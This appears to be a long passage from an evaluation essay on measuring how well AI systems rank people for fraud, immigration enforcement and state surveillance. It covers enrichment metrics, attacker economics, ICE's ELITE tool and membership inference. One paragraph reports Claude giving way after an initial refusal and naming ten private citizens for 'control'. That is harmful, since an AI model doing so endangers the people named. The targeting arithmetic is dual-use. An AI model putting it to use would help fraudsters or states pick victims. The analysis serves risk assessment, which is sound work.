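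Lower values of α suit an attacker with more capacity. With a budget of 10,000, the m = 1 score finds 92 of the people sought and the other system finds about 59. An evaluator who uses BEDROC therefore has to choose α to match a list budget, and it may be simpler to report the count at that budget.

### The ceiling on enrichment

The enrichment factor cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate of the test sample. It reaches this maximum when everyone on the list is a person sought, which makes precision 1.

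*An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening* (Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha, 2024) explains why this is a serious problem for drug discovery. DUD-E, a widely used benchmark, has on average 61 decoys for each active, so about one molecule in 62 is active and the highest enrichment the benchmark can show is about 62. Real screens need much higher enrichment. A laboratory with robots can test hundreds of thousands of random molecules, while a virtual screen typically proposes hundreds. To find as many actives, the virtual screen has to propose molecules that are around 1,000 times as likely to bind as random ones.

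The ceiling distorts results well before a system reaches it. In the million-person example, a score with m = 2 has an enrichment factor of 129 in the top 1,000. In a test sample with 61 other people for every person sought, the same score would have an enrichment factor of about 53 in the top 0.1%. The people sought would already fill 85% of that list, leaving little room for a better system to score higher. Lopes and colleagues call this effect saturation.

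One response is the relative enrichment factor, which is the number of actives found as a percentage of the most the list could hold. This makes scores easier to compare within one benchmark, but a score of 85% on a small sample with a high proportion of actives doesn't show what the system would find in a million people.

An evaluator could build a sample with a realistic base rate, but it would have to be enormous. Brocidiacono and colleagues also point out that most decoy molecules are untested, and that in a large enough collection some would bind by chance. A program that ranked those decoys highly would be penalized for a correct prediction. The same would happen with people if an evaluator assumed, without checking, that they lacked the trait.

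### The Bayes enrichment factor

Brocidiacono and colleagues get around the ceiling by rearranging the formula. Let A mean that a molecule is active, and let S > s mean that its score is above the cutoff s. True enrichment is the chance that a selected molecule is active, divided by the chance that any molecule is:

enrichment = P(A | S > s) / P(A)

Bayes' theorem gives another expression for the top half of this fraction:

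P(A | S > s) = P(S > s | A) × P(A) / P(S > s)

Substitute it, and P(A) cancels:

enrichment = P(S > s | A) / P(S > s)

The base rate cancels out, leaving the share of actives that score above the cutoff divided by the share of all molecules that do. An evaluator can estimate the first share from a set of known actives and the second from a random sample of molecules, whatever the relative sizes of the two sets. Brocidiacono and colleagues call this ratio the Bayes enrichment factor. The random sample can include actives, because the denominator covers all molecules.

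Suppose an evaluator uses the m = 1 system to score 500 people known to have a trait and 10,000 people drawn at random. She sets the cutoff so that ten of the random people, or 0.1%, score above it. On average, about nine of the 500, or 1.8%, will also score above it, so people with the trait are 18 times as likely as random people to do so. To see nine people with the trait in the top 0.1% of an ordinary population with the same base rate, one in 1,000, she would have to score 500,000 people.

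Enrichment can be at most 1 divided by the share selected, so a cutoff at the top 0.1% can show an enrichment of up to 1,000. The smallest share an evaluator can measure is one person in the random sample. The known positives have to be typical of everyone with the trait, and the random sample has to come from the population the attacker would search. If the only fraud victims she can find are those who reported the crime, she will measure how well the system finds victims who report.

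Brocidiacono and colleagues compared the old and new formulas by reanalysing another team's results on DUD-E. The table gives medians across the benchmark's proteins for four of the eight scoring methods. Vina and Vinardo are conventional docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein, and the other two are neural networks.

| Scoring method | Usual formula, top 1% | Bayes, top 1% | Usual formula, top 0.1% | Bayes, top 0.1% |
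|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vina | 7.0 | 7.7 | 11 | 12 |
| Vinardo | 11 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Default (Affinity) | 15 | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Dense (Pose) | 21 | 23 | 42 | 77 |

The two formulas agree closely at 1%. At 0.1% they still agree for the weaker programs, but for the strongest one the usual formula gives little more than half the Bayes figure, which is above the benchmark's ceiling. A benchmark with too few decoys therefore most understates the performance of the best systems, which a safety evaluator most needs to measure correctly.

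### When the benchmark gets harder

Brocidiacono and colleagues then built a new benchmark, BayesBind, with 25 proteins. For each protein they drew 1,000 random molecules from the same collection as the actives, so that a program could not tell the two groups apart by their source. Scores were much lower on this benchmark. On the 11 test proteins, the median Bayes enrichment factor at 1% was 3.6 for the commercial docking program Glide, 1.5 for the neural network program GNINA and 1.3 for Vina, which had scored 7.7 on DUD-E.

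They suggest two reasons. DUD-E favours actives that bind unusually tightly, and its decoys come from a different database, so subtle chemical differences may distinguish them from the actives. Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of decoys in *TopU-LBVS*, changing only the decoys while keeping the training data, the actives and the ratio of 40 decoys to each active the same. The enrichment factor at 1% was 21.2 with randomly chosen decoys and 5.5 with decoys that closely resembled the actives.

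The right figure depends on the purpose. Hard decoys test whether a program can make fine distinctions, while random decoys test how well it would do on an ordinary catalogue. A fraudster's file contains mostly ordinary customers and a few who sound gullible but would never pay, so a test should include both kinds in the proportions he would meet. A random sample of the file does this without anyone deciding who counts as a lookalike.

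BayesBind also showed how a simple method can expose a flawed test. The researchers tried a nearest-neighbour program, which finds the most similar cases in its training data and copies their results. It beat every other program, with enrichments of up to 233 on some proteins. The researchers concluded that the training data contained near-copies of some test cases, and made a smaller version of the benchmark without the proteins on which this program did best. The nearest-neighbour program still beat the more sophisticated programs on the smaller version. A language model that has read the public posts of the people in a test could have a similar advantage.

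### How far to trust a count

A short list contains few of the people being sought, so chance strongly affects the count. Brocidiacono and colleagues assume that enrichment keeps rising towards the top of the list, so they summarise each program by its maximum Bayes enrichment factor, the highest value at any measurable cutoff. The maximum usually occurs at a cutoff that leaves very few molecules. Vina's best result on BayesBind was an enrichment of 50 for one protein, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 100.

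They therefore advise researchers to report the lower end of the interval, the enrichment they can confidently expect a program to reach. This makes sense for a chemist deciding whether to spend money on a screen. A safety evaluator has more reason to fear an underestimate, so she should report the upper end as well. The maximum also needs care. It can never be below 1, because selecting every molecule gives an enrichment of exactly 1, and taking the highest of many noisy values will usually push it above 1 even for a useless score.

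Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, complain that researchers almost never consider this uncertainty before declaring one program better than another. A hit enrichment curve plots recall against the share of the population selected, so it shows how many of their targets an attacker would find at each list length. The curves for the two systems in the BEDROC comparison cross at a length between 4,000 and 5,000 names.

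A rough margin of error for one point on the curve is easy to calculate. If recall is r and the sample contains n persons sought, the standard error is about

√(r(1 − r) / n)

With 1,000 people sought and a recall of 1.8%, the standard error of recall is 0.42 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 1.0% to 2.6% for recall and about 10 to 26 for the enrichment factor. Ash and Hughes-Oliver use a more exact formula because the cutoff depends on the same data as the recall, but with a base rate this low, the correction changes the variance by less than 2%.

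Comparing two systems takes more care because both have ranked the same people. Suppose an AI system finds 18 of 1,000 people sought, a baseline method finds 10, and four of these people are found by both. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the people whom one method found and the other missed, here 14 and 6. It divides the difference by the square root of the total, giving 8/√20, or 1.8, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If both methods had found eight of the same people, the result would be 8/√12, or 2.3, and the same gap would count as significant. These counts are small for McNemar's test, which assumes many disagreements. Ash and Hughes-Oliver developed a method that also allows for the uncertain cutoff, and it was the most effective of the four they compared.

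They also distinguish an interval, which applies to one list length chosen in advance, from a band, which covers the whole curve at once. A band has to be wider, but it remains valid if an evaluator looks along the curve and picks the length at which the AI system seems most impressive.

### The dispute over early-recognition measures

Some researchers think the drawbacks of measures of the top of a list outweigh their benefits. Anthony Nicholls set out criteria for a good measure in a 2008 paper, "What do we know and when do we know it?" As Lopes and colleagues summarise them, a measure should be independent of the size and make-up of the test set, statistically robust, free of adjustable parameters and easy to understand, and its error bounds should be easy to calculate. The AUC does well by these criteria. The enrichment factor depends on the ratio of actives to decoys and on the researcher's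 choice of cutoff, and BEDROC has an adjustable parameter, α.

The complaint about noise is justified. For each setting, Lopes and colleagues simulated 10,000 rankings of 10,000 molecules, 100 of them active. In the top 0.5%, one simulated program had an average enrichment factor of 9.4 with a standard deviation of 4.0, and a much better one averaged 18.1 with a standard deviation of 5.2. If those results vary independently and roughly follow bell curves, a single test of each program would rank the worse one higher about one time in eleven. Using the top 1% instead reduces that to about one in thirty.

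Lopes and colleagues propose their own measure, the power metric, which is recall divided by the sum of recall and the false positive rate. It changes little with the cutoff. But if ROC enrichment is R, the power metric is R/(R + 1), so at any given cutoff the two measures rank programs in the same order. The power metric looks steadier mainly because it compresses large values. An enrichment of 18 becomes 0.95 and an enrichment of 200 becomes 0.995, although the second list would be far more useful to an attacker.

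Sources disagree about whether the choice between the AUC and BEDROC matters in practice. A 2010 review cited results from Nicholls, in which the two measures had a squared correlation of 0.90, as evidence that the AUC was sufficient. The blog post *Do BEDROC results correlate with AUC* (2016) replied that the review had asked the wrong question, because two measures can both be high for good programs and low for bad ones and still disagree about which of two good programs is better. The post compared how the AUC and BEDROC ranked 28 scoring methods on 88 proteins, each repeated 50 times. The median rank correlation was 0.71, so the two rankings often differed. A reader commented that someone picking 100 molecules out of 100,000 would much prefer a measure weighted towards the top, and that the weighting matters less as the selection grows.

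*In silico Guided Drug Repurposing* reports Truchon and Bayly's advice to keep actives below 5% of the test set and to use about 1,000 decoys or more. This makes the measures more stable and limits saturation, but enrichment still has a ceiling. It can't exceed 20 in a test set with 5% actives.

The AUC can also be useful during development. *Resolving Power* (Beam, 2025) compared how well different measures distinguish between models of similar quality. It found that the AUC is generally better at this than the AUPRC, except for strong models applied to rare outcomes, where the AUPRC did better. A developer with a small test set may reasonably use the AUC to choose between two versions of a system, because it uses the rank of every person the system is meant to find, not only the few at the top.

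An evaluator estimating what an attacker could do can base the cutoff on the number of people the attacker can call, so the cutoff isn't arbitrary. For this purpose, a rough count of the people sought within that cutoff is more useful than a precise AUC. Noise in the count is a reason to collect more examples of the people sought and to publish the count with its interval.

Every measure also depends on who else is in the sample, because people who resemble the targets are harder to separate from them than people chosen at random. The base rate, the list budget and the mix of people in the test affect each measure differently.

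| Measure | Base rate | List budget | Test sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | No effect | No effect | Any ratio of persons sought to others |
| Precision at k | Almost proportional to it while persons sought are rare | Usually falls as the list grows | Ratio must match the population, or the evaluator must correct for it |
| Recall at k | Little effect while persons sought are rare, if k/N stays the same | Rises as the list grows | Ratio must be low, as in the population |
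| Enrichment factor | Little effect while persons sought are rare; cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate | Usually falls as the list grows; cannot exceed N/k | Ratio sets the ceiling |
| ROC enrichment | No effect at a fixed false positive rate | Usually falls as the cutoff loosens | Any ratio |
| BEDROC | Little effect while α times the base rate is small | No direct effect; α has to suit the budget | Ratio matters if persons sought are common |
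| Bayes enrichment factor | Little effect while persons sought are rare | Usually falls as the list grows; cannot exceed N/k | Typical persons sought and a random sample of the population, in any ratio |

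## What a ranked list is worth to those who act on it

Precision at k and similar measures are calculated for a fixed number of targets. If a fraudster has time for 1,000 calls, for example, an evaluator counts the victims in the top 1,000. But attackers choose how many people to pursue, depending on what an attempt costs them and what a success brings in, so the same ranking can be very profitable for one attacker and useless to another.

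### The attacker as a classifier

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley analyzed this decision by treating the attacker as someone who runs a classifier. Security engineers had long known that false positives can make a detection system unworkable. Herley pointed out that attackers have false positives too, when they spend effort on people who yield nothing.

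His model has N people, a share d of whom are "viable", meaning that an attack on them would succeed. They are the persons sought, so d is the base rate. Each success brings a net gain G, and each failure costs C. The attacker scores everyone and pursues those above a cutoff. If tp is his recall and fp his false positive rate, then

expected return = (d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C)·N

The first term is what he gains from viable people, and the second is what he wastes on everyone else. If he attacks the whole population, tp and fp are both 1, and he makes a profit only if

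d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, contacting everyone, or contacting people at random, is profitable only when a success brings in more than 99 times the cost of a failure. In the fraudster's file only 0.1% are viable, so the multiple is 999. If a wasted call costs him $5, he has to make more than about $5,000 from each victim to profit.

The same condition applies to a ranked list, with the list's precision in place of d. The AI system's list has a precision of 2% (20 victims in 1,000 calls), so it breaks even when a victim is worth 49 wasted calls, or $245. The fraudster's baseline, calling the oldest customers first, found five victims in 1,000 calls and breaks even at $995. If a typical victim is worth $500, he would lose about $2,500 with the baseline and make about $5,100 with the AI system's list. Targeting uplift would be 15 victims by the usual count, but a fraudster who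 cares about money would not have made the baseline calls, so all 20 victims would be extra.

Herley also found the most profitable cutoff. Each time the attacker lowers it slightly, he adds a few viable people and a larger number of others. This is worth doing until

slope of the ROC curve = ((1 − d)/d)·(C/G)

The slope at any cutoff equals the likelihood ratio at that score. Under the formula, the attacker should therefore continue down the list until the next person's odds of being viable fall to C/G. More victims remain below that point, but finding them would cost more than the attacker would gain from them.

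### How many victims escape

Herley's main example is a score with an AUC of 0.9, much better than the m = 1 score. In the two-bell-curve model, which he also uses, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to m = 1.81. (The paper has 1.18, apparently with two digits swapped.) He calculates, for different slopes, the share of viable people an attacker would pursue at the best cutoff.

| Slope at the best cutoff | AUC 0.9 | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.99 |
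|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.18% | 20.6% | 59.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.19% | 3.52% | 32.1% |

If reaching a victim is worth ten times the cost of a wasted call, the slope for the fraudster's file is about 100. With an AUC of 0.9, his best plan would be to call about 34 people, reaching five victims and missing the other 95. His profit would equal the cost of about 23 calls, which is hardly enough to make the fraud worthwhile.

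If a score has an AUC of 0.9 and attacking the whole top 1% would lose money, the slope could be as low as 30. Herley says it must be about 100, but this assumes that viable people are 100 times as common in the top 1% as in the population. At this AUC, they are only about 30 times as common. With a slope of 30, the attacker would pursue about 17% of viable people instead of 5%.

When the base rate falls, the number of victims can fall by a larger factor. Suppose a success brings in nine times the cost of a failure. If 10% of people are viable, the best slope is 1, and the attacker pursues 24.6% of the population, including 81.8% of the viable people. If only 1% are viable, the best slope is 11, and he pursues 1.63% of the population, including 34% of the viable people. The tenfold fall in the base rate cuts the number of victims by a factor of almost 24, because he also pursues a smaller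 share of the viable people. His profit falls about 32-fold.

The number of victims falls even faster when viable people are very rare. If one success makes up for 100 failures and the share of viable people drops from one in 100,000 to one in a million, the number of victims falls about a thousandfold. In a country of 200 million people, the attacker would go from a handful of victims to none. Herley concludes that many attacks on rare victims pose no economic threat.

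Herley did not expect attackers to solve the problem by building better scores. Training an accurate classifier might take hundreds of known victims, and an attacker who seeks rare people can't find hundreds of them without an accurate classifier. Language models weaken this argument, since a fraudster can ask one to rate gullibility from a written description without supplying any past victims. He still won't know whether the ratings are accurate until he has tried many people, and until then he may badly overestimate his returns. Herley imagines an attacker who believes that his AUC is 0.99, that one success pays for 100 failures and that one person in 1,000 is viable. If the true figures are 0.9, 20 and one in 10,000, he takes in almost 7,000 times less than he expected. An evaluator who published exact hit rates for a working method would help attackers avoid this mistake.

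### When attempts become cheap

AI can also make the calls, which changes C. The table applies Herley's formulas to the fraudster's file of 100,000 customers, with a score of m = 1.5 and a net gain of $1,000 from each of the 100 potential victims.

| Cost of a wasted attempt | People to contact | Victims reached | Profit with the ranking | Profit from contacting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 310 | 11 | $4,600 | −$1.9 million |
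| $5 | 3,450 | 37 | $20,300 | −$400,000 |
| $1 | 22,700 | 77 | $54,700 | $100 |
| $0.10 | 78,400 | 99 | $91,100 | $90,000 |
| $0.01 | 99,000 | 100 | $99,000 | $99,000 |

The ranking is worth most to an attacker when each attempt costs about $1, the cost at which contacting everyone just breaks even. At $20 he can use only the very top of the list, and at ten cents the ranking adds about 1% to his profit. Herley gives spam as the extreme case, where an attempt costs almost nothing and the attacker has no reason to leave anyone out.

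As the cost of each attempt falls, the ranking becomes less valuable, but the number of victims rises from 11 to 100. An evaluator who tested only how well an AI model ranks people would miss this increase. She would also need to know how much of the attack itself the model can carry out.

There is little public evidence on what automated fraud now costs to run. The most useful case is the network of fake dating apps in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. The AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 90 for each person they reached. The report does not give the cost of a conversation or the revenue from one, so nobody can calculate C or G from it. It does describe the work the operators could not automate. They recruited gig workers, about one for every three AI personas, to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which helped convince users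 that the apps were genuine. The operators paid these workers for each message, call and follow.

In an operation like this, text conversations are nearly free but human time is scarce, so the operators could have gained by ranking people before a video call. The software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Anthropic does not say whether the operators also tracked who seemed most likely to pay.

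Other kinds of fraud are limited by different resources. Herley notes that criminals can steal passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they need to recruit and manage money mules, who move the stolen funds. A blackmailer or a recruiter of informants may be limited by the need for secrecy, because anyone he approaches by mistake could report him.

An attacker can also run out of money before his first success. Suppose one person in 10,000 is viable and a success is worth 1,000 failures. Herley's formula then gives a slope of about 10, so the attacker should go a long way down the list. If each attempt costs $20 and he has $10,000, he can afford 500 attempts, and Herley puts the chance that all of them fail at 60%. This assumes that everyone he tries is only as likely to be viable as the last person above the cutoff. With an AUC of 0.9, people above the cutoff are on average about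 2.4 times as likely to be viable as that last person, so the chance is about 30%, and lower still if he starts at the top.

Herley is still right that an attacker with a small budget must be cautious. He suggests that an attacker who needs a victim every 20 attempts should use a slope of 500 instead of 10. With the same score, that attacker would pursue about 0.6% of viable people instead of 36%. A well-funded attacker can continue through long runs of failures until results approach the average, so the same AI system may be worth far more to a state or a large criminal group than to a lone fraudster.

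### Checking the people on the list

Attackers can rank a population with little effort, check the people at the top, and save the labor-intensive part of the attack for those who pass.

The scam emails in Herley's title work in a similar way. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long correspondence. In one online catalogue of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% some other West African country, although the story had become notorious. Herley argues that an implausible story puts off people who would have caught on later, after wasting the scammer's time, so those who reply have selected themselves as promising victims.

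An attacker with a ranked list has to do the selecting himself, and likelihood ratios show how much a check adds. The m = 1 score puts 18 persons sought in the top 1,000 of a million people. Suppose the attacker then checks all 1,000, perhaps by reading each person's messages closely, and 80% of persons sought pass but only 4% of the others do. The check has a likelihood ratio of 80/4, or 20. If it is independent of the first score, the ratios multiply:

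odds after the check = base-rate odds × ratio for being listed × ratio for passing

The base-rate odds are 1 to 999. Being in the top 1,000 multiplies them by 18.3, the ROC enrichment at that cutoff, and passing the check multiplies them by 20. The resulting odds are about 0.37 to 1, or a 27% chance. Of the top 1,000, about 14 of the 18 people sought pass the check, along with 39 of the 982 others.

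The attacker now has about 54 names, 27% of them correct. If he had skipped the check and taken the 54 highest scorers, only about two would have been people he was looking for. A second independent check with the same ratio would raise the share of correct names to 88%. Two or three weak sources of evidence can therefore produce a list that is reliable about individuals, though none comes close alone.

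The ratios multiply only if the errors are independent, meaning that people the first score wrongly listed are no more likely to pass the check than others without the trait. Often they are more likely to pass. Suppose the first score rates people as gullible because they write trustingly, and the second check reads the same messages. The check might pass 4% of ordinary customers but 30% of the trusting writers who were wrongly listed. Its likelihood ratio on the list is then 80/30, or 2.7, and those who pass have less than a 5% chance of being the people sought. An evaluator therefore has to measure a check on people who are already on the list, because a ratio from the general population can be several times too high.

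The two-bell-curve model gives a formula for a related case, in which the attacker adds two scores together. If each has the same m, and the correlation between them within each group is ρ, the combined score has

m_combined = m × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Combining two independent scores, each with m = 1, gives a score with m = 1.41. This puts about 45 of the people sought in the top 1,000, compared with 18 for one score alone. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the number is 26. If the correlation is 1, the second score adds nothing and the number stays at 18. Asking the same AI model twice about the same posts probably gives scores with a correlation closer to 1 than to 0.

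Checking used to require people, which limited how many names an attacker could check. If an AI system can do the checking, he can start with a longer list. The top 10,000 names under the m = 1 score include 92 persons sought. The independent check from the first example would leave about 470 names, including 74 persons sought. That is about five times the 14 he would find by checking only 1,000 names, even though the ranking is as weak as before.

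### ELITE and the choice of where to go

The best-documented case of a government working from scores like these is ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a tool from the data company Palantir that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which revealed the tool in January 2026, describes a map of people whom ICE might deport. An officer who selects someone sees a dossier and a score from 0 to 100 for how likely that person is to be at the address shown. According to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is. The two example scores in the user guide are 98.95 and 77.25.

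The score applies only to the address, and a high score does not mean that ICE may lawfully arrest the person who lives there. Some of the addresses come from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) quotes the health research organisation KFF, which thinks such data probably can't separate immigrants without legal status from everyone else. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security answered Bove's questions about how ICE uses the tool.

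ICE officers use the score to decide whether an address is worth a visit and to find areas where many possible targets seem to live close together, according to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*. An officer can draw a boundary around a neighbourhood on the map and bring up everyone inside it. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* quotes an ICE officer who testified that teams choose denser areas and would not visit a house with a single pin and a 10% chance that the person lived there.

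Arithmetic explains that preference. If the scores are accurate probabilities, their sum is the number of people a team can expect to find in an area. A house with one pin at 10% has an expected count of 0.1. An apartment complex with 30 such pins has an expected count of three, and a 96% chance of at least one person if the errors are independent. Each of the 30 leads is as weak as the one the officer would ignore, but the team makes only one trip to check them all. Scores too weak to justify visiting any single address can therefore still be useful for selecting areas.

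The arithmetic depends on whether a score of 10 means a 10% chance, and the evidence on that is discouraging. In February 2026, Mustafa Kasubhai, a federal judge in Oregon, cited testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking," "not accurate". Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that the testimony also established that the map showed people with an "immigration nexus". This could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities, including by immigrants who came lawfully and later became citizens.

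The Oregon case also shows officers narrowing a list in stages. Intelligence from the Portland field office led them to an apartment complex that one officer called "target rich" because owners of several vehicles there had a criminal or immigration nexus. They ran licence plates through a database, then followed a van whose registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. During the arrests, an officer photographed a woman and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app. The app returned a "similar person" for that photograph and someone else for a second one.

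If these stages had been independent and informative, the odds would have risen sharply from one to the next. But a link to immigration helped to select both the area and the vehicles, so a naturalised citizen wrongly included at the first stage could easily pass the second. When two photographs of one woman match two different people, the matches do little to establish who she is.

ICE also pays for a more careful check. In *Skip Tracing / Process Serving*, a request for information, ICE seeks firms that can verify addresses with commercial data and physical observation. Skip tracing means finding people who have moved. HigherGov (2025), a site that lists government contracts, puts the total at about 1.5 million cases. 404 Media's *ICE Plans to Spend $180 Million on Bounty Hunters to Stalk Immigrants* reports a maximum budget that works out to about $120 a case.

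404 Media's *Contractor Recruiting People on LinkedIn to Physically Track Immigrants for ICE* reports that a pilot project planned to pay more than that, offering former police and military officers $300 for each address they verified in person. At that price, visiting all 1.5 million addresses would cost $450 million, two and a half times the whole budget. Anyone running the programme would have to choose which addresses to visit, and a score can help them choose even if it is often wrong.

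The Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports that contractors may receive 50,000 cases a month and earn bonuses for speed and accuracy. It also lists $57.1 million in new orders to 14 companies in August 2026. Paying a bonus for accuracy requires a record of which addresses were right, so ICE or its contractors probably have a hit rate for this stage, but they have not made it public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an outside analysis that found ICE had not disclosed how it vets the information or corrects errors.

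The published accounts of ELITE give no hit rate either. Testimony that its leads are inaccurate does not show whether the tool makes a team ten times as likely to find someone or does no better than a list of neighbourhoods where many immigrants live. Kasubhai found that officers had targeted Woodburn and similar towns because many agricultural workers lived there. ICE did not need ELITE to know that, so an estimate of how much ELITE improves targeting would have to compare it with using that knowledge alone. The estimate would also need the number of visits at each score and the number that found the right person.

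### Claude in state surveillance

Anthropic's September report describes governments that used a general-purpose model to choose people to target. A unit linked to Iranian security agencies had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets, and Claude named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. The organisation behind the unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. In China, a police academy student asked Claude for help with a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring of their movements.

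Another Chinese operation, aimed at religious communities, once needed many teams of analysts. Anthropic says a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says of these cases that AI has made state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target.

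In Herley's terms, the cost of investigating someone has fallen much further than the cost of acting against them. Questioning or following a person still takes officers. A security bureau that can suddenly investigate thousands of people a month will produce more names than its officers can handle, so a ranking of those names will be more useful to it.

Anthropic gives no hit rates for any of these operations. It does not report how many of the 39 accounts belonged to active opponents of the Iranian government, or whether a search for a few political slogans would have found the same accounts. The company could see what the operators asked for and what Claude produced, but often not what happened next. Daily use of the output does not show that it is right, because an office that must file a daily report may accept any plausible list.

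Banning the accounts did not always stop the work. Mali's intelligence service had a consultant use Claude to design a surveillance platform, which then ran on other models inside the country. Klein told Axios that some operators switch to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards hinder them. An evaluation of one company's model may therefore overstate how much it improves targeting if a freely available model already ranks people almost as well.

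### Who pays for a wrong pick

Herley's C includes only the attacker's own losses. A state that stops the wrong person wastes some of its officers' time, but most of the harm falls on the person stopped. If the state ignores that harm, C stays small compared with G, the best slope is low, and the state can go far down the list.

Wrong picks may even look like successes to the people who make them. Biometric Update's report on the Oregon case includes testimony from an ICE agent that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. If an unlawful arrest counts towards the eight, it helps the team meet its target as much as a lawful one would.

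Courts can make wrong picks more burdensome for the agency that acts on them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* summarises the Oregon lawsuit, in which two residents challenged warrantless arrests. Judge Kasubhai ordered ICE to stop making such arrests unless the officer first finds probable cause to think that the particular person would escape before a warrant could arrive. ICE must also report every 30 days on each warrantless arrest. Government lawyers argued that a January memo from the agency's acting director had already dealt with the problem, but the judge doubted that it matched what officers were doing. The order applies only in Oregon, and the government appealed in April 2026. The Chinese and Iranian operators in Anthropic's report probably face no comparable check.

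Some state operations do need to avoid mistakes. The China-aligned operators who tried to recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria had to approach them one at a time, and a single wrong approach could have exposed the whole effort. They would have cared about the first few dozen names on the list. A police force that can question people openly might question the top 100,000. With the m = 1 score and a population of a million, it would find about 390 of the 1,000 people it wanted and question about 99,600 others.

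## How privacy researchers score inference attacks

An AI model can leak information about the people whose records it was trained on. Privacy researchers usually measure this with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model only on records of patients with HIV, correctly identifying someone's record as training data reveals their diagnosis. For years researchers graded these attacks by accuracy or AUC, which has the same problem as checking the fraudster's list one name at a time.

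### Recall at a very low false positive rate

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that researchers should instead report the true positive rate, which is another name for recall, at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. They imagined two attacks. A selective attack is certain about 0.1% of people and tosses a coin for everyone else. A uniform attack is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. The selective attack's accuracy is also 50.05%:

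0.1% × 100% + 99.9% × 50% = 50.05%

Suppose the test covers 100,000 people whose records were in the training data and 100,000 whose records were not. The selective attack classifies 200 of them with certainty, and 100 of those 200 were in the data.

| | Selective attack | Uniform attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.05% | 50.05% |
| Correct among the 100 most confident "in the data" guesses | 100 | about 50 |
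| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Recall at a 0.001% false positive rate | 0.101% | 0.001% |

At a 0.1% false positive rate, the selective attack looks only twice as good, because its random guesses add about 100 correct identifications to the 100 it is certain of. At 0.001%, it looks a hundred times as good. Because a single cutoff can hide most of the difference, Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to publish the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which spread out the very low false positive rates.

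Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a real attack. A model's loss, meaning its error on one example, tends to be lower on examples from the training data. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs and kept another 25,000 aside. Guessing that low-loss photographs came from the training data gave an accuracy of 60%. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, the guess was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The 1% with the highest loss all came from outside the training data. The attack was therefore good at recognising photographs from outside the training data, which is little help to someone trying to identify those inside it.

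Low loss is a poor guide to whether a photograph was in the training data, because some photographs are easy to classify whether or not the model has seen them. Carlini and colleagues corrected for this with the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains many "shadow models" that imitate the target, some with a given photograph and some without it. He fits a bell curve to the photograph's losses in each group, then calculates how much better the target's loss fits the curve for models trained with the photograph than the curve for models trained without it. LiRA's accuracy was 63.7%, against 60.0% for the most accurate earlier attack, but at low false positive rates it found about ten times as many training examples.

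Carlini and colleagues preferred these rates to precision because the base rate is often unknown. But a false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds stricter than it is. At that rate, even a system that found all 100 victims in the fraudster's file would also flag about 100 of the 99,900 other customers, so about half the names on its list would be wrong.

### LiRA against better-trained models

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, objected that LiRA's results came from models unusually easy to attack. Those models were far more confident about their training data than about new data, which a competent developer would try to prevent. Earlier tests had also assumed that half of all candidates were in the training data, and had let the attacker set the cutoff using the target's labelled data. Jebreel and colleagues made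 the attacker set it using shadow models instead. This table shows LiRA's results on the same kind of photographs, with a cutoff meant to give a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| How the developer trained the model | Model's accuracy on new photographs | LiRA's recall | LiRA's precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original tests | 93.6% | 10.2% | 51% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.8% | 22% |
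| The same, starting from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.6% | 5% |

The better models leaked less, so the developer did not have to give up accuracy for privacy. At 5% precision, 95% of the records the attack flags were not in the training data. Random guessing would give 1% precision, so the attack's list still contains about five times as many training examples as a random list of the same length. Jebreel and colleagues accept that such results may provide targets for further investigation, even though they are weak evidence about any individual.

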